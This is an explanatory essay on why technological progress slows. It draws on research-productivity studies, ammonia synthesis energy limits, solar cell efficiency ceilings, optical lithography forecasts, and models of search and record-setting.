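# Why Technological Progress Slows: Physical Limits, Exhausted Ideas, Complexity and Demand

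## What it means for progress to slow

Technological progress is improvement in what people can do with their tools or in what it costs them to do it, such as getting more grain from a field or more calculation for a dollar. It rarely continues at the same pace forever. A technology's progress can slow for at least four reasons.

- The technology may be close to a hard ceiling, a bound on performance that follows from physical law or mathematics and holds for every design. No kettle can boil a litre of water with less heat than the water has to absorb.
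- Designers may already have found the easier ideas, which economists call fishing out. Someone listing the world's countries from memory writes down the first hundred quickly and can spend the rest of the evening on the last ten.
- The parts of the system may depend on one another so heavily that changing one forces changes in others, a condition known as design complexity. A head teacher who moves one lesson in a full school timetable has to find another room, a free teacher and a new slot for whatever was there before.
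- The next improvement may be worth little to the people who would pay for it, which is shrinking demand. A wristwatch that gains a second a month is good enough for nearly everyone, so hardly anyone pays extra for one that gains a tenth of a second.

Several of these causes can act at once, and all of them produce much the same graph, a rising line that flattens.

### The S-curve

The progress of a technology is usually drawn as an S-curve, in which performance rises slowly with time or effort, then fast, then levels off. The management consultant Richard Foster made the curve popular in the 1980s, and business schools still teach it. In *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture at MIT's business school, Murray (2008) explains the shape by what research teams do at each stage. At first they experiment, fail often and learn. Then they settle on an overall architecture, the problems become narrower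 and better defined, and gains come quickly. Eventually they run into natural limits, which depend on the architecture they chose. Murray's examples include the sailing ship, which depends on the power of the wind.

A flattening curve is therefore usually taken to mean that a physical limit is near, and sometimes one is. Phthalic anhydride is an industrial chemical used in paints and soft plastics, and manufacturers used to make it from naphthalene. Murray recounts that between 1940 and 1958, scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other firms put about 100 person-years into the process, and yields rose steadily. A further 70 person-years up to 1972 achieved little, and then progress stopped. The process had reached a real limit, but one that applied only to naphthalene, which contains more carbon than the product needs. A pound of naphthalene gives about 1.2 pounds of product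 at best, while a pound of orthoxylene, another starting material, gives 1.4 pounds. Manufacturers stayed with naphthalene for a while partly because orthoxylene cost about 20% more until oil refiners began to supply more of it in the early 1960s.

The mathematics of the curve gives the usual reading less help. The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic equation:

dy/dt = g · y · (1 − y/u)

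Here y is performance, g is the early growth rate and u is the level at which y settles. While y is tiny compared with u, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The yearly gain is largest when y reaches half of u, then shrinks towards zero. The level u need not be a physical limit. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), which models booms and busts in linked technologies, applies logistic growth to performance, production volume or demand, with u as the carrying capacity of the market. Fitting the curve to data gives an estimate of u but doesn't show what causes the limit. There may also be no limit. If performance grows with the logarithm of effort, every doubling of effort adds the same amount, so the graph of performance against effort keeps getting flatter but eventually passes any given level.

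Whether progress appears to slow also depends on the choice of axes. Murray cites work by Clayton Christensen, the business scholar, on disk drives, whose storage density rose about 34% a year from 1970 to 1989. Density plotted against time showed no sign of an S-curve, and when it was plotted against engineering effort, each unit of work brought a bigger improvement than the last. For computer chips, the answer depends on which measure is on the vertical axis. Clock frequency, power and the speed of a single thread of instructions have all levelled off or slowed sharply, as *Toward a new AI winter?* notes, while the number of transistors per chip kept climbing because manufacturers added more cores (separate processors on one chip). Murray advises treating the S-curve as a tool for starting a discussion, not as a "scientific reality".

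### Research productivity

A plot of performance against time also leaves out how hard people worked for the gains. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, put the effort back in with a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the rate of improvement divided by the research effort that produces it. If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 4,000 to raise it at the same rate, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

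Bloom and colleagues calculate the "number of researchers" by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Clancy illustrates this in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the evidence for the OECD. An industry that spends 20 million dollars when a scientist earns 20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, and so does one that spends 80 million when a scientist earns 80,000. The measure includes spending on laboratory equipment as well as on people. It also gives less weight to weaker recruits, provided they earn less.

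Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at the same percentage rate indefinitely. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption field by field. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

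Bloom, Jones and colleagues explain the calculation in their 2017 working paper of the same title. For output, they assume a constant growth rate from 1971 of about 35% a year, equivalent to doubling every two years. For input, they add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. With growth constant, the whole fall in productivity comes from the rise in spending, and the size of the fall depends on whose spending they count. The most conservative count gives an 8-fold fall, which is still large. Counting only Intel and AMD gives a 352-fold fall, but that figure deserves little weight because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the rise in its spending mostly reflects its own growth.

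The other cases vary more than the headline suggests. This is a selection from the results of Bloom and colleagues:

| Case | Measure of output | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn, 1969–2009, seed research only | Growth in yield | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold |
| Corn, 1969–2009, with crop protection | Growth in yield | Up 5-fold | Down 12-fold |
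| Cotton, 1969–2009, with crop protection | Growth in yield | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold |
| All cancers, 1975–2006, all publications | Years of life saved | Up 3.5-fold | Down 1.2-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006, clinical trials | Years of life saved | Up 16-fold | Down 23-fold |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Growth in total factor productivity | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |

Cotton is an exception when research on pesticides and herbicides counts as effort. In medicine, the economists used publications and clinical trials as proxies for research effort. Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell. In 1985 each clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one.

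The row for the whole economy shows that research productivity fell there too, so opening new fields, as people did when they moved from steam to electricity to semiconductors, did not offset the decline within existing ones. The measure of output here is total factor productivity, roughly the part of economic output that more labour and capital cannot account for. It is a crude measure because, as Clancy points out, it can change for reasons that have little to do with technology, such as consumers spending more on services or workers moving house less often. But most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, and slower growth contributes less than a factor of two.

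Despite the 18-fold figure, chips had the mildest diminishing returns of any case for which Bloom and colleagues made an estimate. They compare the fall in research productivity with the progress made, writing research productivity as proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level of technology and β measures how fast further progress gets harder. For chips, research productivity fell about 7% a year while density grew 35% a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Each 1% gain in chip density therefore lowered research productivity by about 0.2%. For the US economy, β is more than 3, so each 1% gain in the economy's productivity lowered research productivity by more than 3%. Research productivity fell quickly in chips because the industry kept adding researchers and went through so many doublings. The economists suggest that the industry did this because demand for better chips was growing fast enough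 to make the expense worthwhile.

This arithmetic doesn't show why progress slows. Research productivity is growth divided by research effort, so the same 18-fold fall would appear whether chips were nearing a physical limit, engineers had used up the easy improvements, or each change to a chip now required changes throughout the factory. When demand shrinks, research effort falls because companies hire fewer researchers, and growth slows even if each researcher achieves as much as before. A change in demand can also lower measured productivity when customers start to want something else. For example, chip designers have shifted some of their work from speed to saving energy, which a transistor count doesn't measure.

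Researchers have also proposed explanations outside these four. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may do more research to defend their market position, and that governments may be spending too little on basic science. Clancy adds an ageing scientific workforce and the habit of judging scientists by citations. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes that ideas are the scarce part.

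Scott Alexander, who wrote about a conference on the paper for the blog Slate Star Codex, thinks the easy ideas are gone. He contrasts phosphorus, discovered in 1669 by a man examining his own urine, with element 117, for which an international team needed a rare isotope from Tennessee, a reactor and a particle accelerator in Russia, and theorists around the world to interpret the signal. The comparison does not isolate one cause. Element 117 lasted only a few milliseconds, so it was hard to discover because of physics as much as because people had already found the easier elements.

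### The choice of scale

Whether progress has slowed can depend on how it is measured. Suppose engineers raise a machine's efficiency from 98% to 99%. Useful output rises by about 1%, while losses halve. The first figure matters for the electricity bill, and the second matters for cooling, because there is half as much waste heat to remove. Halving the losses again raises efficiency by only half a percentage point, to 99.5%. If engineers keep halving losses at regular intervals, progress is steady when measured by losses but slows when measured by efficiency.

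Steady absolute gains produce a similar disagreement. In Clancy's example, US corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Yields grew from about 100 bushels per acre to about 150, so the annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Research productivity therefore fell by a third under the definition Bloom and colleagues use, but it did not fall if gains are measured in bushels.

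Bloom and colleagues call their unit of ideas "just a convenient definition" and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For medicine, they measured absolute rather than percentage gains, because American life expectancy has risen by a fairly even 1.8 years per decade since 1950.

The economist Brad DeLong doubted that percentages were the right default. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, compared the 25-fold rise in chip researchers reported in an early draft of the paper with the 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, which had made chips about 32 million times as dense. He asked whether it was really surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million took 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two. In absolute terms, the latest doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first, or more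 than a million times as much per researcher. Research productivity in chips therefore fell 25-fold if progress is measured in percentages, but rose more than a millionfold if it is measured in absolute density. DeLong questioned the percentage scale again that September in *Should-Read* (2017), asking, "But why should that be the benchmark?"

There are two decent reasons to measure progress in percentages. The first is that in the standard models of growth theory, as Clancy explains, steady percentage growth in technology goes with steady percentage growth in income per person, so percentages are the natural unit for studying living standards. The second is that a discovery may improve a technology by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Michael Webb, one of the paper's four authors, told the conference that a new material which makes transistors 5% smaller lets 5% more of them fit on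 a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. That is convincing for transistors but less obviously true of corn, where a better variety might just as well add a fixed number of bushels.

Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, accepts the percentages but argues that the result should not surprise anyone. Income per person in the US has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run. If growth had kept pace with the roughly 25-fold rise in the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year, which nobody expected before the paper came out. He therefore thinks the sensible starting assumption is that steady percentage growth requires an exponentially growing research effort. If so, a fall in research productivity is no evidence that universities or funders have recently gone wrong. Alexander concedes that this does not explain why researchers cannot keep up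 their rate of discovery.

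## Hard physical ceilings and ceilings on one kind of design

Makers of phthalic anhydride reached a physical limit with naphthalene, then got past it by switching to another raw material. Engineers use "physical limit" to mean at least three different things. Raising water from a well can illustrate them.

- A hard ceiling holds for every design. Lifting a tonne of water 100 metres takes at least 0.98 megajoules, its weight times the height, whatever does the lifting. Computing has a similar bound in Landauer's limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information can take.
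- A design-class ceiling also follows from physical law, but it holds only for one kind of design. A pump that sits at the top of a well and sucks cannot raise water more than about 10 metres, because the pressure of the atmosphere does the actual pushing. A pump at the bottom of the well escapes that limit.
- A practical limit depends on the materials, parts, skills and money that engineers have at the time. The pump at the bottom might fail beyond 300 metres because its seals leak, and better seals would take it further.

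Headroom is the gap between present performance and a stated ceiling. A pump that uses 1.5 megajoules to lift the tonne of water could save at most about 0.5 megajoules, a third of what it uses now. The same pump is 65% efficient, so its headroom can also be given as 35 percentage points. Neither figure is very informative unless the ceiling and the scale are stated.

The kind of limit matters most when we ask what a smarter designer could do. A smarter designer here means a person, team or AI system that proposes better candidate designs or judges them more accurately, rather than only trying more of them.

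### Ammonia synthesis

Ammonia is the raw material for nearly all nitrogen fertiliser, which helps to grow close to half the world's food, according to *Energy Efficiency and CO2 Emissions in Ammonia Production*, a 2009 briefing from the fertiliser industry's trade association, IFA. Factories make ammonia by the Haber–Bosch process. They produce hydrogen, usually by reacting natural gas with steam, then mix it with nitrogen from the air and pass the mixture over an iron catalyst at 400–450°C and at least 150 times atmospheric pressure. Only about 15% of the gas reacts on each pass, so the plant removes the ammonia and sends the rest through again.

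Making a tonne of ammonia from nitrogen and water takes at least 18.6 gigajoules (GJ), whatever the factory's design. Burning the ammonia releases that much energy and turns it back into nitrogen and water. If a factory could make ammonia with less, its owner could burn it, remake it and gain energy from nothing each time, which would violate conservation of energy. *Current and future role of Haber–Bosch ammonia in a carbon-free energy landscape* (Smith, Hill and Torrente-Murciano, 2020) takes 18.6 GJ as the minimum, and the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, gives about 19 GJ.

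| Plant or process | Energy per tonne of ammonia | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plants of the mid-1950s | More than 60 GJ | Smith and colleagues |
| Best available technology, coal | 42 GJ | IFA |
| Average of 93 plants surveyed in 2008 | 36.6 GJ | IFA |
| Best available technology, natural gas | 28 GJ | IFA |
| Minimum with hydrogen from methane | 22.2 GJ | Smith and colleagues |
| Minimum with hydrogen from splitting water | 21.3 GJ | Smith and colleagues |
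| Minimum for direct electrochemical synthesis | 19.9 GJ | Smith and colleagues |
| Minimum for any process | 18.6 GJ | Smith and colleagues |

The best gas-fed ammonia plants use 28 GJ per tonne, so reaching the minimum possible, 18.6 GJ, would save another 9.4 GJ, or about a third of their present consumption. Designers have already removed roughly 32 of the 41 GJ that older plants used above that minimum, halving the energy needed per tonne. It can't be halved again, because 14 GJ is below the minimum.

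The largest saving came from replacing coal with natural gas. Centrifugal compressors, bigger plants, better catalysts and the reuse of waste heat accounted for much of the rest. *Introduction to Ammonia Production*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains that until about 1950 engineers treated an ammonia plant as a collection of unrelated units. Over the next three decades they learned to design it as a whole.

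Progress slowed sharply after 1990. Smith and colleagues point out that a gas-fed plant from 1995 would still meet the modern standard for best available technology. The hard ceiling alone cannot explain this, because it would still allow energy use to fall by a third. Part of the explanation is a ceiling on one kind of design. Any plant that gets its hydrogen from methane needs at least 22.2 GJ, of which 17.7 GJ is the methane that supplies the hydrogen and 4.5 GJ is the fuel that heats the furnace. No other part of the plant gets hot enough to replace that fuel. That leaves only 5.8 GJ to save, about a fifth of present use.

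Most of the remaining waste comes from the way the parts of the plant fit together. Engineers use the furnace's ample spare heat to make steam for the turbines that drive the compressors. These turbines turn only about 45% of the energy they receive into useful work, and in the 1995 plant they account for 6.6 GJ of losses per tonne, 60% of the total. Electric motors of the same size are 95–97% efficient, but fitting them to an existing gas-fed plant would leave the steam unused, so the change makes most sense when the furnace is removed too.

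An all-electric plant would get its hydrogen by splitting water in machines called electrolysers. Smith and colleagues estimate that, with electrolysers at 60% efficiency, the plant would need 38.2 GJ per tonne, of which 35.5 GJ goes into the hydrogen. The best gas-fed plants use much less. If electrolysers reached 80%, which laboratory versions have done but with poor durability, the same calculation gives about 29 GJ. The electric route has a lower minimum energy requirement than the methane route but starts further above that minimum. The comparison also counts a gigajoule of electricity as equal to a gigajoule of gas, which understates the electric plant's energy use wherever power stations burn gas to supply it.

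Carbon emissions give a stronger reason to change the process. A good gas-fed plant emits 1.5–1.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of ammonia. The chemistry of making hydrogen from methane accounts for 1.22 tonnes of this, which no gain in efficiency can remove. Smith and colleagues estimate that a wind-powered plant emits 0.12–0.53 tonnes, including emissions from making the turbines. Switching to wind power can therefore cut emissions by two-thirds or more, even when there is little energy left to save.

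Many plants also use far more energy than the best existing technology requires. In the survey of 93 plants, which together made about a quarter of the world's ammonia, energy use ranged from 27.0 to 58.2 GJ per tonne. The average plant used 8.6 GJ per tonne more than the best new designs, a gap almost as large as the one between those designs and the thermodynamic minimum. Bringing the average plant up to the level of the best designs depends more on money than on new ideas. IFA reported that modernising an old plant sometimes cost more than 20 million dollars.

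### Solar cells

Solar cells show a ceiling on one kind of design more clearly, because researchers have recently gone past one. An ordinary cell has a single junction, the boundary in a semiconductor such as silicon where the cell separates electric charges to produce a current. However well it is made, such a cell can turn only about a third of ordinary sunlight into electricity.

1. Sunlight arrives as photons, packets of energy that physicists measure in electronvolts (eV). A blue photon carries about 2.7 eV, a red one about 1.8 eV and many infrared ones less than 1 eV.
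2. An electron in a semiconductor has to gain a minimum amount of energy, the band gap, before it can move freely and contribute to a current. Silicon's band gap is 1.12 eV. A photon with less energy than this passes through, and the cell gets nothing from it.
3. A photon with more energy than the gap frees one electron, which quickly loses the surplus as heat. In silicon, a blue photon therefore contributes at most 1.12 eV and wastes about 1.6 eV.
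4. Some of the freed electrons fall back and emit light before they can leave the cell. Even a perfect cell has this loss, because any material that absorbs light of a given colour also emits it. It lowers the efficiency by roughly another 10%, according to *Photo-physics of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Semiconductor Thin Films* (2023).

Choosing a different semiconductor helps only up to a point. A smaller band gap lets the cell use more of the photons but get less energy from each, while a larger gap does the reverse. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser treated the sun as a blackbody at 6,000 kelvin and calculated a maximum efficiency of 30%, for a band gap of 1.1 eV. *Compositional and Interface Engineering of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Thin Films* (2024) gives a limit of 33.7%, at an optimal band gap of 1.34 eV, for the spectrum that solar engineers now use as their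 standard.

Even this limit depends on what counts as a single-junction cell. Shockley and Queisser assumed that the cell absorbs every photon above the band gap. Bercx, Saniz and colleagues (2017), in *Exceeding the Shockley-Queisser limit within the detailed balance framework*, dropped that assumption and found that a cell with a thinner absorbing layer can sometimes beat the limit for its band gap. A cell that absorbs perfectly also re-emits the most, so absorbing slightly less light can raise efficiency by reducing re-emission. The effect is most likely in materials with small band gaps, so it is more a correction to the theory than a route to much better cells.

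The single-junction records are now fairly close to the limit. In September 2026 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi reached 28.29% with silicon (Bellini, 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*). A gallium arsenide cell had reached 29.1% in 2018, and it was still the best single-junction cell listed in *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025). The Shockley–Queisser limit leaves silicon at most 5.4 percentage points of headroom. The real headroom is smaller, because the calculation assumes that electrons are lost only by emitting light, and silicon also loses them in other ways.

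Tandem cells can exceed the single-junction limit by stacking two junctions with different band gaps. The upper cell, which has the larger gap, absorbs the more energetic photons and lets the rest through to the lower cell. If the upper gap is 1.74 eV, the tandem wastes about 1 eV of a blue photon's energy, instead of the 1.6 eV that silicon alone would waste, and it still uses infrared photons just above silicon's gap. *Designing III-V Multijunction Solar Cells on Silicon* (2013) puts the limit for two junctions at 42.2%, or 41.9% if the lower cell is silicon.

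LONGi's tandem solar cells place a perovskite, a type of crystal that manufacturers can deposit as a thin film, on top of silicon. They reached 33.9% efficiency in November 2023, just above the 33.7% limit for a single junction. By July 2026 the record was 35.5% (Ojha, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*). LONGi's rival JinkoSolar has reported 35.24% with a different type of silicon cell underneath.

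LONGi's record silicon cell reaches 84% of the single-junction efficiency limit, and its record tandem cell reaches 85% of the limit for a tandem built on silicon. The tandem produces a quarter more electricity from the same light, almost entirely because its limit is higher.

Cells with more junctions than a tandem have a higher ceiling because they waste less of each photon's energy, and concentrating the light with lenses or mirrors raises the limit for any number of junctions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Energy Harvesting from Outgoing Thermal Radiation* (2017) gives 40.7% for one junction under the strongest possible concentration and 86.8% for an infinite stack. The limit for an infinite stack still applies to only one kind of design, because the calculation assumes materials that emit light as readily as they absorb it. The Landsberg limit drops that assumption and depends only on the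 energy and entropy of the light. It is about 93% with the sun at 6,000 kelvin and the converter at 300, and no device of any kind can exceed it.

| Kind of converter | Ceiling | High measured result |
|---|---|---|
| One junction, ordinary sunlight | 33.7% | 29.1% (gallium arsenide), 28.29% (silicon) |
| Two junctions with silicon below, ordinary sunlight | 41.9% | 35.5% |
| Infinite stack, full concentration | 86.8% | 47.6% (four junctions) |
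| Any device, full concentration | About 93% | 47.6% (four junctions) |

pv magazine Australia (2022) reported the four-junction result, which came from the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany. Solar cells could improve on today's silicon cells by about a fifth if they are limited to a single junction in ordinary sunlight, or more than threefold if any device is allowed.

Besides stacking, another way around the limit is singlet fission, the subject of *Singlet Fission Photovoltaics* (2022). One energetic photon produces two excited electrons, so less of its energy turns to heat. This removes the assumption in step 3 that each photon can free only one electron.

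Manufacturing and cost also limit the efficiency of the panels customers can buy, and these practical limits don't follow from a material's band gap. Large panels are harder to make than small cells. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) summarises the June 2026 edition of the efficiency tables, in which the best tandem cell of one square centimetre reached 35.2%, one of 261 square centimetres reached 34.3%, and a full panel of 1.7 square metres reached 29.4%. The best ordinary silicon panel reached 26.4%, so the tandem's advantage shrinks from about seven percentage points in small cells to three in full panels. Cost holds back other designs. A five-junction cell reached 38.8% in ordinary sunlight in 2013, but cells of that type use expensive semiconductors that few buyers outside the space industry can justify.

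### Optical lithography

Practical limits are easy to mistake for physical ones when an equation is involved. In optical lithography, chipmakers use light to print circuits. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist, and project onto it the image of a template, the mask. They then wash away the exposed resist and use the pattern that remains to build one layer of the chip. The finer the image, the smaller the circuit. The smallest feature that the projecting machine can print is given by the Rayleigh criterion:

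smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k1 covers nearly everything else, including the quality of the resist and how tightly the factory controls its process. A typical machine of the late 1970s used light of 436 nanometres, a numerical aperture of 0.167 and a k1 of about 1.0. It could print features as small as about 2,600 nanometres (1.0 × 436 / 0.167), or 2.6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

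Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced the industry's beliefs about the limits of this technology, using more than a hundred interviews and data on every development project for these machines from 1962 to 1986. From 1977 onwards, experts confidently predicted that optical lithography would soon reach its limit. They thought wavelengths much below 240 nanometres would be impractical and expected no real change in the lens or in k1. The formula then gave 240 / 0.167 nanometres, or about 1.4 micrometres. They expected machines using X-rays and electron beams, which have far shorter wavelengths, to take over before the end of the 1980s.

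In 1994 optical machines still dominated production and were printing lines much narrower than one micrometre. The Rayleigh criterion had held throughout, but the values people put into it had changed.

The most revealing of those numbers is the numerical aperture of 0.167. A wider lens prints finer features but has a shallower depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer over which the image stays sharp:

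depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Here k2 is about 0.5. In the early 1980s chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature, because wafers were not perfectly flat and focusing was not perfectly accurate. Setting the depth of focus equal to three times the smallest feature makes the wavelength cancel out:

numerical aperture = k2 / (3 × k1) = 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.167

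So the figure depended partly on the number 3, which was the margin for error a factory needed. As chipmakers learned to control their processes better, they accepted a ratio of one to one. With that ratio, the same equation allows a numerical aperture of 0.5, three times as large, with no change in the laws of optics.

Two other beliefs supported the 0.167 figure, and both also proved wrong. The leading machines of the 1970s focused light with an arrangement of mirrors that made a larger aperture very difficult. Machines with glass lenses, which appeared in 1978, did not have this problem. Experts also regarded lens-making as a mature science with little left to discover, but Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, entered the business in the early 1980s and made a series of breakthroughs that Western rivals took years to match. Meanwhile, better resists and process control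 lowered k1 to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in more controlled conditions.

The next table shows the formula's results for successive sets of numbers. The last row uses typical values for the immersion machines that chipmakers adopted later, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

| Machine or forecast | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | k1 | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
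| In use, late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 µm |
| Limit predicted in the late 1970s | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.4 µm |
| Same wavelength, wider lens | 240 nm | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 µm |
| Same lens, best k1 of the early 1990s | 240 nm | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 µm |
| Immersion machine | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.27 | 0.04 µm |

The wavelength accounts for surprisingly little of the improvement. From the predicted limit to the immersion machine, features shrank about 37-fold. The shorter wavelength contributed a factor of only 1.2, while the lens contributed 8 and k1 nearly 4. (Henderson calls the 240-nanometre source the "i-line", a name that normally belongs to light of 365 nanometres. With that wavelength the predicted limit would have been 2.2 micrometres, and the forecast would look even worse.)

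When Henderson was writing, experts had revised the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected optical machines to stay at the leading edge for another three or four years. The immersion machine shows that this forecast was wrong too. It also exceeded the ceiling for lenses surrounded by air, which cannot have a numerical aperture above 1. Water raises that ceiling because it bends light more strongly than air does. For closely packed lines printed in one exposure, k1 cannot fall below 0.25. Chipmakers got round that limit by splitting a pattern across several exposures.

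Henderson concludes that predicting a technology's limits from its internal logic is likely to be "fundamentally misleading". The evidence is convincing for lithography, but her conclusion goes too far as a general rule. The minimum energy needed to make ammonia also comes from basic physics, and no improvement in technology will lower it. She also chose an industry in which the forecasts had conspicuously failed, so the case cannot show how often such forecasts are right.

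Her explanation of why the mistake lasted applies more widely. Years of steady work on one design had taught people what lenses and factories could do, and they came to treat that knowledge as fixed. Such a belief can also be self-fulfilling. IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. If X-ray machines had arrived on time, optical lithography would have stopped improving near the predicted limit, and the forecast of a physical limit would have seemed correct. But the early X-ray machines were designed for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, and by 1994 they needed to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. They also required fragile masks drawn at the same size as the finished circuit, while optical masks could be five times larger.

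### What a smarter designer could change

Better design cannot move a hard ceiling. The energy needed to make ammonia can be cut by at most another third, and each saving is likely to be harder than the one before. After that, progress requires a different goal, such as cutting ammonia's carbon emissions or growing the same crops with less fertiliser, since farmers want the harvest rather than the ammonia itself.

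To get past a ceiling on one kind of design, the designer has to find another kind and make it work, and finding it may be the easier step. In theory, a solar cell with two junctions is more efficient than a cell with one under any reasonable assumptions. But a tandem panel, which uses two junctions, still needs an upper layer that manufacturers can deposit evenly over more than a square metre and that survives for years outdoors. Better judgement about which materials to try would help, but the designer would still have to build the panels and test them outdoors.

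Practical limits leave the most room for improvement, though the improvement may come from outside the machine that seems to have the problem. Optical lithography kept advancing because of work by lens-makers, resist chemists and factory engineers. Even a brilliant designer in 1977 could not have got below 1.4 micrometres while accepting the existing numerical aperture, k1 and factory margin for error. A designer who asked where the aperture of 0.167 came from could have traced it to an f-number of 3, which was a feature of that lens design.

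## How search runs out of easy ideas

Fishing out can slow progress even when a technology is far from any limit. It happens in two ways. The first is depletion, in which each discovery leaves one fewer to make, just as each catch leaves fewer fish in a pond. The second is record-setting, in which ideas aren't used up, but a new one counts only if it beats the best so far. This is why world records in athletics become rarer even when athletes are no worse than before.

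### Depletion

Discoveries run out when there is a fixed number of things to find and each counts only once. The naturally occurring chemical elements are an example, because nobody can discover oxygen a second time.

Suppose a field contains 50 easy discoveries and 50 hard ones, and each year its researchers find half of the remaining easy ones and 5% of the remaining hard ones. On average they make 27.5 discoveries in the first year and fewer than three in the sixth. By then the rate of discovery has fallen by about 90%, but the pool has shrunk by only about 60%, because nearly all the remaining discoveries are hard.

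New discoveries can also restock the pool of ideas. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, starts from the idea that inventors learn from earlier successes which components work well together, so a new pairing opens the way to further inventions. He found that US patents have made fewer and fewer new connections between technologies since the 1950s. He also estimated that the number of later patent applications prompted by each patent has gradually fallen since the 1940s. His estimates fit a pool that empties unless new discoveries restock it, though the evidence is indirect because patents don't show what was left to find.

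### Record-setting

In much of engineering, only the best design matters. A farmer who can plant the highest-yielding variety has little reason to plant the tenth best. Suppose breeders test varieties picked at random from the same population. After N tests, the chance that the next variety beats all the previous ones is 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 varieties is equally likely to be the best. That chance is one in ten after nine tests and one in a thousand after 999.

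The thousandth variety is as good, on average, as the first, and is less likely to set a record only because it has to beat the 999 before it. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that the chance of a new record falls in this way for essentially any continuous distribution of quality, with or without a maximum. This chance is an average, so an unusually good early find makes the next record even less likely. The size of the pool does not matter either, provided the breeders pick at random and have not exhausted it. A falling success rate therefore does not show, on its own, that a pool is nearly empty or that quality is close to a ceiling.

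Adding up the chances gives the expected number of records in N tests:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

The breeders can expect about 2.9 records in their first ten tests and only 4.6 more in the next 990.

Sugarcane breeding in Barbados followed a similar course. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) describes a research station that grew seedlings from random crossings. The station released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 the breeders started a second programme, deliberately crossing plants with the traits they wanted, and by 1939 it had produced 14 important varieties. It tested about 1,800 seedlings for each of the first five and 2,700 for each of the next nine, while the old programme needed 13,000 per variety over the same decade.

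Depletion is an unlikely explanation, because sugarcane genes can combine in far more ways than a station could ever test. The old programme's seedlings had to beat the results of decades of selection. They may also have had to compete with the new programme's varieties, which would explain part of the gap. The rise from 1,800 to 2,700 suggests that the new programme was already starting to slow too.

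### Kortum's search model

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) applies the idea of record-setting to a whole economy. It tries to explain why research employment in the United States grew sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), sets out the argument in detail.

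1. Researchers have ideas at a steady rate. Each idea is a technique for making one of many products, and its quality is a random draw from a distribution that never changes.
2. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. After N ideas the chance of that is about 1/N, so the yearly number of patents per product is roughly this year's ideas divided by all past ideas.
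3. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, this year's ideas settle at about 4% of all past ideas. Each product then gets a new patent about once every 25 years, whether the economy has a thousand researchers or a million. If the number of researchers stays fixed, patents dwindle, because each year's ideas are a smaller and smaller share of the total.
4. A constant flow of patents produces constant percentage growth only if the average patent improves on the previous best by the same percentage, however good the previous best was.

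The first three steps work for any distribution, but step 4 allows only one kind. Let P(q) be the chance that an idea has a quality above q, and set the lowest possible quality at 1. If the current best is x, the chance that a record-breaking idea is at least y times as good is P(xy)/P(x). For this to be the same at every x, it must equal its value at x = 1, which is P(y). So P(xy) = P(x) × P(y), and the only distributions that satisfy this are power laws:

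P(q) = q^(−a)

Statisticians call this the Pareto distribution. The exponent a measures how rare outstanding ideas are. If a is 2, one idea in four has a quality above 2, one in 16 above 4 and one in 64 above 8. A quarter of the ideas that break the current record will at least double it, however high that record is.

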